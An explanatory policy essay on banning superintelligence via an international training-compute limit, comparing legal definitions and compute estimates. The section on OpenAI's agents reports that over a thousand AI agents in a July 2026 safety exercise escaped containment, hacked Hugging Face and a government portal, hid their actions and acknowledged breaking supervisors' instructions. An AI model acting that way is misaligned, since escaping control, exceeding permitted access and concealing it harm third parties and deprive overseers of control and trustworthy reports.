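# An International Compute Limit Aimed Only at Preventing Superintelligence

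## What would a limit aimed only at superintelligence permit and forbid?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners have argued that governments should ban its development by international agreement and allow other AI work to continue. One way to implement such an agreement is to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a single model.

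The best-known text behind the idea is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. In an accompanying note, the institute grants that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, but points out that many companies also want to build, within the coming decade, systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its concerns about such systems range from people losing their economic role to human extinction. Lawmakers and other writers define superintelligence differently.

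The signatories seldom agree on much else. They include the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*. Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

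The Statement had more than 700 signatures on launch day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and almost 65,000 by the end of that month. Its page has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A sidebar on the institute's page for the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gives a higher total of 134,015. That sidebar also lists a declaration from March 2026, so its figure is probably more recent.

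*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell, who wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. His description fits the proposal's two conditions, acceptance by scientists and by the public, better than it fits the word "prohibition". Nobody could lawfully build superintelligence until both conditions were met, and the signatories name no one to judge whether they had been.

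Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected to waiting for proof of safety, the part that Russell stressed. He could not see how existing research would go on in the meantime. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball said he would have kept quiet about a plain "we shouldn't do this ever".

The signatories also name no compute figure, treaty or body to enforce the ban, and critics attacked this at once, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* records. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, answered that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that governments can enforce a child labour law far more easily. He is surely right, since an inspector can see a child in a factory but can't tell by walking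 through a data centre whether the model in training there will turn out superintelligent. An inspector can find out how many chips the building holds and how long they have been running, so a compute limit would be easier to enforce.

### Training compute, and limits on it

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs are close to what the developer wants. Each adjustment takes floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

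An engineer can estimate the total before a run begins, and in two independent ways. The hardware gives one estimate:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in practice × seconds of training

A regulator who knows the chips and dates of a training run can check what a developer claims about the model, because the run's total computation can be estimated from either the hardware or the model's design. A hypothetical run on 20,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second (roughly the rating of the widely used Nvidia H100 AI chip), would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations (FLOP) if the chips averaged 40% of their rated speed over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Training a language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one). A model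 with a trillion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would therefore also need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers usually train models in stages, and a compute limit has to specify which stages count. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If the limit covered only pre-training, a developer could stop just below it and keep improving the model through post-training for as long as its budget allowed.

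Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a company may run many copies at once, and many models do better on hard problems when they have more computation to reason with. A compute limit that only forbids training runs above a stated total would not restrict inference, so a company could run a permitted model on as many chips as it owned.

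Regulators like compute because they can measure or estimate it before a model exists, whereas they can test a model's abilities only after it has been trained. Large amounts of compute also require scarce equipment. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs to make them. A training run like the invented one above would draw tens of megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide.

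Governments already use compute thresholds, but so far only to trigger duties, not to forbid anything. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must do extra testing and reporting. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP; Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) covers both rules and treats such thresholds as an initial filter that picks out, with little effort, the models that deserve a closer look.

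A compute limit would need a more accurate threshold than a rule that uses compute as a filter. A regulator using a filter can correct a mistake afterwards by examining the model, but under a prohibition there is no model to examine. Compute measures the effort that goes into training, and only loosely the ability of the resulting model. A wasteful run can use a great deal of compute and produce a mediocre model, and researchers keep finding methods that get more ability from the same amount.

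### A pause, a capability ban and a ban on superintelligence alone

Proposals to restrict advanced AI differ in what they are trying to stop. For three of these aims, the table shows what would happen to a chatbot in use today, the larger model its developer plans for next year, and a company's training run intended to produce a system better than all humans.

| Aim | Chatbot in use today | Next year's larger model | Run intended to surpass all humans |
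|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on all frontier training | Stays in use | Nobody may train it until the pause ends | Nobody may start it until the pause ends |
| Ban on one dangerous capability | Stays in use if it passes a test for that capability | Developer may train it at any size; release depends on the test | Developer may start it; the test comes afterwards |
| Ban on superintelligence alone | Stays in use | Allowed, unless it might itself be superintelligence | Nobody may start it until the conditions for lifting the ban hold |

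The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023. It asked all AI companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The institute wrote that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and it wanted researchers to keep making existing systems more accurate and safer. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Elon Musk signed it and later founded his own AI company, xAI, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Chatbots in everyday use have long since overtaken GPT-4, so a new pause would need a new reference point. Any pause starts at the frontier of the day, so it would forbid training next year's more powerful models.

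A capability ban targets a particular harm. For example, a government might forbid any model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The AFP report connects the Statement with a call, published a month earlier, for an international agreement on "red lines" of this general sort by the end of 2026. Model size matters little for such a ban, and a small specialised model may be more dangerous than a large one. Biden's order accounted for this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general threshold.

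A capability ban would also cover superintelligence indirectly, because a system that beats human experts at everything would beat them at the forbidden weapons science. But the developer would learn this by testing a system that already existed, which is the situation that people who fear losing control of it most want to avoid. The developer might also satisfy the rule by training the system to refuse requests about weapons, and the law would then place no further limits on it.

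Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues for the third aim. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* calls for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence while other AI development continues for science, defence and economic competitiveness, and contrasts this with proposals to "pace" all AI. In the two easy cases, Miotti's ban would permit the chatbot and forbid any company from setting out to surpass humanity.

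It is harder to say whether the limit would permit next year's model. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as a rule that, under anything like present conditions, nobody may take an action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. He adds that the Statement's most vocal critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view a reasonable version of the rule would barely affect AI development during that time. This is a good reply to the charge that the signatories want to stop all AI. But the rule depends heavily on a forecast, because "substantial" is not a number and the developer of next year's model will have its own view of the odds. A rule based on intentions would be no easier to enforce, because a company can describe the same training run as an attempt at superintelligence or as work on a better programming assistant.

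A compute limit would make a training run's legality depend on how much compute it used, rather than on a forecast of what the model could do. Any run over the limit would be illegal, but an attempt to build a model that surpasses all humans would be legal if it stayed under. Everyone could tell in advance whether a planned run was allowed. Whether the limit separated superintelligence from ordinary AI would depend on where governments set it.

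Politicians sometimes combine these aims. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*, the bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. That pause would also delay next year's model.

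### Where to put the limit, and whether it would come in time

Critics can accept everything so far and still doubt that a compute limit would work, because forbidding only superintelligence requires knowing roughly how much training compute it would take, and nobody knows that. Nolan found no consensus on when superintelligence will arrive, or whether it will. The more aggressive estimates put it in the late 2020s, others put it much later, and some researchers doubt that current technology can get there at all. These disagreements affect where to set the limit. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2029 should worry about the next few generations of training runs, while someone who thinks current methods are a dead end has no reason to believe that danger begins at any particular amount of compute.

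If governments set the limit too high, it would permit a training run that produces superintelligence, and if they set it too low, it would forbid ordinary models and effectively impose a pause. The usual remedy is a safety margin, setting the limit below the lowest amount of compute that anyone seriously thinks dangerous. Because opinions differ so widely on what that amount is, the margin would have to be large, and some draft treaties do set their limits below the training compute of today's largest models.

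The other objection is that a limit set well above today's models changes nothing until a company is ready to cross it. Until then, companies can keep building data centres and training stronger models, and they can use those models for AI research. The strongest models allowed under the limit might then find a way to build superintelligence with less compute than the limit allows. Government inspectors would also face their first real test when the company and its home country had the most at stake.

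Some critics therefore want governments to act on the models that come before superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted by Common Dreams, would stop the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international. Miotti disagrees, arguing that slowing the approach does nothing to address the threat of extinction and that only a prohibition on superintelligence will. They disagree about where the danger begins. If it begins with superintelligence, and officials can recognise its approach, governments can leave the next frontier models alone. If models below the limit could escape human control, or do the research that leads to superintelligence, the limit would have to be low enough to stop them too, and it would no longer permit the ordinary AI that Miotti wants to keep.

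## How is superintelligence defined, and do today's models meet the definitions?

A ban on superintelligence alone works only if officials can distinguish it from the AI that stays legal. Researchers, campaigners and lawmakers worried about superintelligence have written at least seven definitions of it, and a model can meet one while falling far short of another. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the British technology minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" around both human-level AI and superintelligence.

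Comparative definitions of superintelligence measure an AI against human performance, while threat definitions are based on what an AI could do to a state or to humanity as a whole. A few texts combine the two.

### Measuring AI against people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he used it for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An unbeatable chess program doesn't qualify, because it is good at only one thing. The Future of Life Institute's note to the 2025 Statement has a similar definition, but the system must outperform "all humans", which seems to mean beating the best living mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation.

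A definition proposed in the US Senate is less demanding. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. The bill counts an AI as superintelligent only if it can work autonomously for long stretches "in open-ended environments", can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly defeat human control.

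A year later, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar used almost the same comparison without the other two conditions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their planned bill, applies the term to any system whose mental abilities "match or exceed" those of people in "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

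This wording covers human-level AI, because it includes systems that match people without surpassing them. It may also cover weaker systems, since human-level AI usually means a system as good as capable people at most cognitive tasks, and "a broad range" could be fewer than most. A model could therefore become illegal as superintelligence before many researchers would call it human-level.

When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, they dropped "match" from the definition. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) shortened this to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The omission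 of "across most domains" matters because a system can exceed human ability in a single domain, as a pocket calculator does in arithmetic.

Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend on how such phrases are read. Suppose a system beats a typical professional at 70 of 100 kinds of cognitive work, but beats the world's best expert at only 30. It easily meets the first Sanders-Casar wording. It meets the second if "human" means a typical professional, because it wins at most of the 100 kinds, but not if "human" means the best expert. It fails the Future of Life Institute's definition, which requires it to beat everyone at nearly all 100.

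To apply a comparative definition, examiners would need a list of tasks, an agreed group of people to compare the system with, a rule for how many tasks it must outperform them on and by what margin, and results for one system across the whole list. Testing a system this way is laborious but ordinary work, at least if the tests are reliable. But none of these definitions supplies the list, the group or the margin, so two honest examiners could reach opposite verdicts from the same scores.

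### Measuring the threat to a state

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) first describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". But the treaty's article of definitions defines it as any AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would let it "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An AI could meet this second definition even if it were worse than humans at some tasks, such as writing poetry.

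Sanders and Casar's definition can similarly be met without a comparison with humans. In the September summary, it also covers systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is much easier than overthrowing one, and a system that is good at propaganda might be able to do it. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government.

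ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for Britain, defines superintelligence without comparing AI to humans. The definition covers AI systems that can seriously damage the country's security through their capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

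The weakest verb on that list is "circumvent", since a criminal who hides from the police circumvents them without neutralising them. The definition also doesn't require the AI to act on its own or to be good at more than one thing. On a literal reading, adaptive malware that a hostile state used to blind police computers could count as superintelligence if it seriously damaged national security, though few people who fear superintelligence have that in mind.

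Sobel has also proposed a "kill switch" clause that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the clause as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence, but that is hard to square with the text. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* leaves superintelligence out of its list of defined terms. The word appears near the end, among the topics that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months. One topic is AI systems that could endanger national security on their own, slip out of human control and "upend international stability", including systems "described as" superintelligent. The clause therefore uses superintelligence as an example of a dangerous system, without saying which systems fit the description.

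Evidence that an AI meets a threat definition is harder to get, because nobody can test an AI against a real army. Examiners would have to rely on war games, simulated attacks and tests of separate skills. ControlAI's bill names four such skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Much of the evidence would be secret, since few governments would publish a study of what could defeat their own forces. The result would also depend on the opponent. An AI able to overwhelm a small state's police might fail against Britain's, and better defences could mean that an unchanged system no longer meets the definition.

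### Applying the definitions to OpenAI's agents

The obvious system to test against the definitions is the one Sanders and Casar cite. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a safety exercise with AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own. More than a thousand of the agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

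Only what these agents did can count. The sponsors' later press release lists hacking, the creation of new viruses and the automation of AI research as things AI has recently done, but it doesn't claim that one system did all three. The definitions apply to a system, and adding up the best feats of several systems would make almost any of them easier to meet. (It is unclear whether a thousand cooperating copies are one system or a thousand.)

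| Definition | Key words | Do the July 2026 agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | "greatly exceeds" humans in "virtually all domains of interest" | No |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | "match or exceed" humans across "most domains or tasks", plus autonomy and self-modification | Undecided |
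| Sanders and Casar, first summary, 2026 | "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or able to disempower humanity | Arguably yes |
| Sanders and Casar, bill as introduced, 2026 | "exceeds" humans "across most domains", or able to "destroy or disempower humanity" | Undecided on the comparison; no on the threat |
| Scher and colleagues, treaty text, 2025 | able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" | No |
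| ControlAI, UK bill | able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities | Undecided |
| Sobel, UK amendment | able to "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" | No |

A break-in can prove that agents have some abilities but not that they lack others, so the "no" verdicts mean that the evidence comes nowhere near meeting the definition. Human hackers break into companies too, so the episode puts the agents roughly level with skilled people at one kind of work, and perhaps ahead in speed and numbers. That is far short of greatly exceeding people at virtually everything. The agents also failed at concealment, one of the few things they clearly attempted.

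Of the definitions in the table, the agents come closest to meeting Sanders and Casar's first summary. They found their own way onto the internet, broke into another company's servers, coordinated through tens of thousands of messages and tried to cover their tracks. This probably counts as performing a broad range of tasks at a skilled human level. It was all hacking, which is arguably one domain, but the summary reads "domains or tasks". The press release of the same day describes a broader ban that extends to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", and breaking out of containment looks like another ability of that sort.

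The case can't be decided under the 23 September wording. A hack doesn't show whether a system exceeds people at law, medicine or teaching, and the sponsors' summary of the definition doesn't list the domains to check. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the same problem and two more. The agents did act without supervision in an open-ended environment, but their assignment was narrow, and the bill requires "broad objectives". The accounts of the break-in also give no sign that the agents could alter themselves.

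The incident does not show that today's models meet the threat definitions. Gizmodo judged it nowhere near as disastrous as some of the scenarios in Bostrom's book, and hacking one company is no evidence of an ability to destroy humanity. The hack does show that the agents would break rules, but that is separate from how much they could do. Sobel's amendment joins its three phrases with "and", so a system must meet all three. The agents escaped human oversight for a while, but they did not upend international stability.

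ControlAI's definition is the hardest to apply to today's models. The agents got around a company's controls, but not those of any British authority. They might well have been able to get around a police force's controls too, but whether they could then have seriously damaged national security is a guess. The question is not far-fetched, since OpenAI's bots also hacked an Australian government portal (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). A court would need classified assessments to settle it.

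### "Super intelligence" as an official name for AI

The US government has made the terminology more confusing. On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents, because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. He also said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he did not know the word already had a specific meaning in the field.

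He kept to the new usage at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, where he told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "stifle SI". By SI he meant AI in general, including chatbots and factory robots.

A listener could easily take this as rejecting only a ban on superintelligence, but Trump was rejecting international rules on any AI, which would include such a ban. The opposite mistake could do more damage in a negotiation, because a treaty that prohibited "super intelligence" without defining it would, in the US government's vocabulary, prohibit AI itself. Treaty lawyers read words in their ordinary meaning unless the parties clearly intended a special one, and for one of the two most important parties, the ordinary meaning now covers every AI product on sale. American negotiators would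 have to accept either a definition in the text or a different word.

### What a treaty definition needs

A treaty definition has to let one government show that another has broken the rules, preferably before the forbidden system exists. Rival governments can easily disagree about words such as "broad" or "greatly". Scher and colleagues note that governments have often agreed on numbers to avoid such disputes. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

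Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI by what it can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Their draft still defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, but if a developer exceeds the limits on training compute without permission from the treaty's technical body, the parties must assume that the developer is aiming at superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only how much computation took place. Developers' duties under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also depend on compute, beginning at 10^26 operations. The bill's definition of superintelligence affects only what the testing programme studies and reports to Congress.

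The definition must also cover superintelligence created by accident. The international protocol on blinding lasers forbids weapons "specifically designed" to blind people, so it would not cover someone who built one by mistake. A developer could well create superintelligence by mistake, so Scher and colleagues also forbid activities that "materially advance" towards it. The term "artificial intelligence" is also hard to define. They concede that their definition of it may be broad enough to include spellcheckers, but a definition limited to today's methods would encourage researchers to develop new methods that it doesn't cover.

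Someone also has to settle disputes over definitions and limits. In ControlAI's bill, whether a model has made a "material" improvement in a dangerous skill depends on the view of a person with relevant expertise. A British court could resolve a dispute about that by hearing witnesses, but two rival governments would each bring their own experts. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China can each veto decisions of the technical body, so if they disagreed about changing a limit, the existing one would normally stay in force.

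Under this presumption, inspectors would hardly need the definition of superintelligence. A company that trained a weather model above the limit without permission would legally count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever it intended. The technical body could authorise exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but the company would have to ask first.

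## How much training compute would superintelligence take?

A treaty that treats every unauthorised training run above a compute limit as an attempt at superintelligence has to specify the limit. Setting it with a safety margin requires an estimate of how much training compute superintelligence would take. The best-known estimates are for less capable systems, either human-level AI or "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These estimates still give a rough lower bound, because an AI that greatly outperforms people should take at least as much compute as one that matches them, provided developers use the same methods. But they range from about 10^24 FLOP to about 10^41 FLOP, a factor of 10^17.

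### Estimates from the human brain

The human brain is the only proven example of general intelligence, so several researchers started their estimates there. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One models the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Another takes the compute machines need to imitate one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy budget to calculate an upper limit. Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He also warned that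 he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations per second is about the speed of one H100 chip, so if he is right, every large data centre already has the hardware to run a human-level AI. Training takes much more compute. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image classifier needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but its developers used about 10^19 to train it, a billion times more.

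Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra took up the training question. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, compared the training of a transformative model with several processes that produced human intelligence, which she called anchors. The simplest is one person's life. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second, over the 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) that a person takes to reach peak productivity, performs

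10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra thought this figure was far too low for a machine. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly what a person would read in a hundred lifetimes, and was far from transformative. Babies may also be born with evolved abilities, such as a sensitivity to faces and to the structure of language. Cotra therefore raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10^27. She then raised it to 10^28, because companies could already afford the lower amounts and none had produced a transformative model.

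At the other extreme, Cotra counted the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons appeared. Most of those animals were tiny, so she took a nematode worm as typical, with about 10^4 operations a second, and assumed that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. That makes 10^25 operations a second. Evolution has had about 10^16 seconds (some 600 million years) to work with, which gives

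10^25 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Evolution lasted about ten million times longer than the growth of one person, and the animals alive at any moment did about ten billion times as much computing as one brain. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the whole gap of seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the two calculations. The calculations reflect different assumptions about what a training run has to reproduce. If it only has to do what a growing child does, the lower figure is a reasonable guide. If it also has to rediscover everything that evolution built into the child's brain before birth, the requirement could be near the higher figure, although evolution was probably very inefficient.

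Cotra put most weight on cases in between. These assume a neural network that performs 10^16 operations for each second of experience, ten times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Its training compute is then

operations per second of experience × seconds per learning example × number of examples.

The middle term, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. About a second is enough to check a prediction of the next word, but checking whether a model has become better at learning a new profession might take months. With a horizon of about nine hours, Cotra's median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which implies about 10^14 examples. The median falls to 10^31 FLOP with a horizon of half a minute and rises to 10^38 with a horizon of a year. She named the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

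| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's growth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples about half a minute long | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As few parameters as the human genome has bytes, with examples lasting years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples about nine hours long | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
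| Neural network, long horizon | Examples about a year long | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training resembles all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Higher still | 10% |

All these figures assume the methods of 2020. The probabilities are Cotra's own judgement, and she said others could reasonably choose different ones.

Tom Davidson extended this work in a 2023 report for the same foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He estimated how quickly AI would go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, given that AI systems would speed up AI research. His median for the training compute needed to reach 100% was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, though he called the exact amount highly uncertain. This figure was an assumption in his model informed by Cotra's estimate,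 so it doesn't independently confirm hers.

### Estimates from scaling laws

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tried to do without the brain. Its Direct Approach starts from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. For a language model, the error is a score that falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used a law of this form:

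error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can perfectly predict what a person will write next. The rest of the error is avoidable, and with Epoch AI's central values (A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), halving it takes about a hundred times as much compute.

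Such laws have held over many orders of magnitude, but they can't show when superintelligence will arrive. If a developer goes from a training run of 10^25 FLOP to one of 10^27, the formula predicts that the avoidable error will fall from about 0.14 to about 0.07, which the developer can check after training. It doesn't predict whether the new model can find a flaw in a bank's software or do a chemist's job. The error is an average over all kinds of text, most of it easy to predict, so a large gain in a rare and difficult skill may barely change it. The developer has to test for the skill separately.

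Post-training adds to the problem, because the formula describes only how well a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies taught existing models to reason instead of pre-training ever larger ones, and for a time got similar gains with much less compute. Two models with the same pre-training and prediction error can therefore have very different abilities.

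Barnett and Besiroglu knew that they had to translate the error into something more meaningful. They imagined an expert who reads a model's output and tries to tell whether a human specialist wrote it. The more text the expert needs, the better the model. If the expert stops reading once 90% sure, the amount is roughly

tokens needed = 1.76 × slowdown ÷ avoidable error,

where the slowdown is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect statistician would. The researchers then assumed that a model whose scientific writing experts can't tell from the real thing must be about as competent as a scientist.

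Epoch AI's version uses a slowdown of about 53 and requires that the expert need about 21,000 tokens, a little under four scientific papers. The avoidable error then has to fall to about 0.0044. At 10^25 FLOP it is about thirty times higher, so the developer must halve it about five times. Each halving takes a hundred times more compute, which brings the total to roughly 10^35 FLOP.

This is meant as an upper bound, because a program can be competent without imitating people perfectly. For example, it can play brilliant Go and still be easy to distinguish from a human player. Epoch AI therefore multiplied the distance between its estimates and 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which turns 10^35 into about 10^32. The 5/7 is a judgement, and the slowdown is a guess based on a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. Epoch AI also corrected for the fact that about 10^25 FLOP had not produced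 transformative AI. With its assumptions about investment and progress in methods, the model's median date for transformative AI was 2029.

Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the method, described its result as a forecast of an upper bound, valid only if scaling laws continue to hold. They would have to hold for about ten orders of magnitude of compute beyond the largest training runs of 2023. The method is also of little use for estimating the compute needed for superintelligence, because it measures how closely a model resembles human specialists, and there is no superhuman author for a model to imitate.

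### Corrections since 2023

Cotra's work became famous for forecasting transformative AI around 2050, which many people in the field now think is too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, found that she was close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated how fast researchers would find methods that need less compute. She had assumed gains of about 30% a year, and the later figure was about 200%. The article also reports that in 2025 John Crox put newer numbers into Davidson's model and got a forecast of human-level AI in 2030.

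These corrections changed how fast developers approach the requirement, but not the requirement itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast hardly moves if one drops every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. That gives some support to the middle of the range. But a more plausible date is weak evidence for a compute figure, because a lower requirement and slower progress can give the same date as a higher requirement and faster progress.

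The article also rules out the shortest horizon, because today's models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet they are not human-level. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the length of the tasks a model can complete is different from the length of the examples it needed in training. A model might learn to do long projects mostly from short examples.

### What the largest models show

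According to Epoch AI, the largest publicly known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 4's predecessor, Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI expected around 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 if the trend held.

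Most of these numbers are outside estimates, and some are little better than guesses. Epoch AI based its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the likely size of earlier Anthropic models, and labels it "Speculative". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it worked backwards from comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and got a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Developers have not disclosed the training compute of the closed models of 2026. Extrapolating fivefold annual growth gives about 2.5 × 10^27 for a run a year after Grok 4, but Grok 4 may or may not still be the largest training run.

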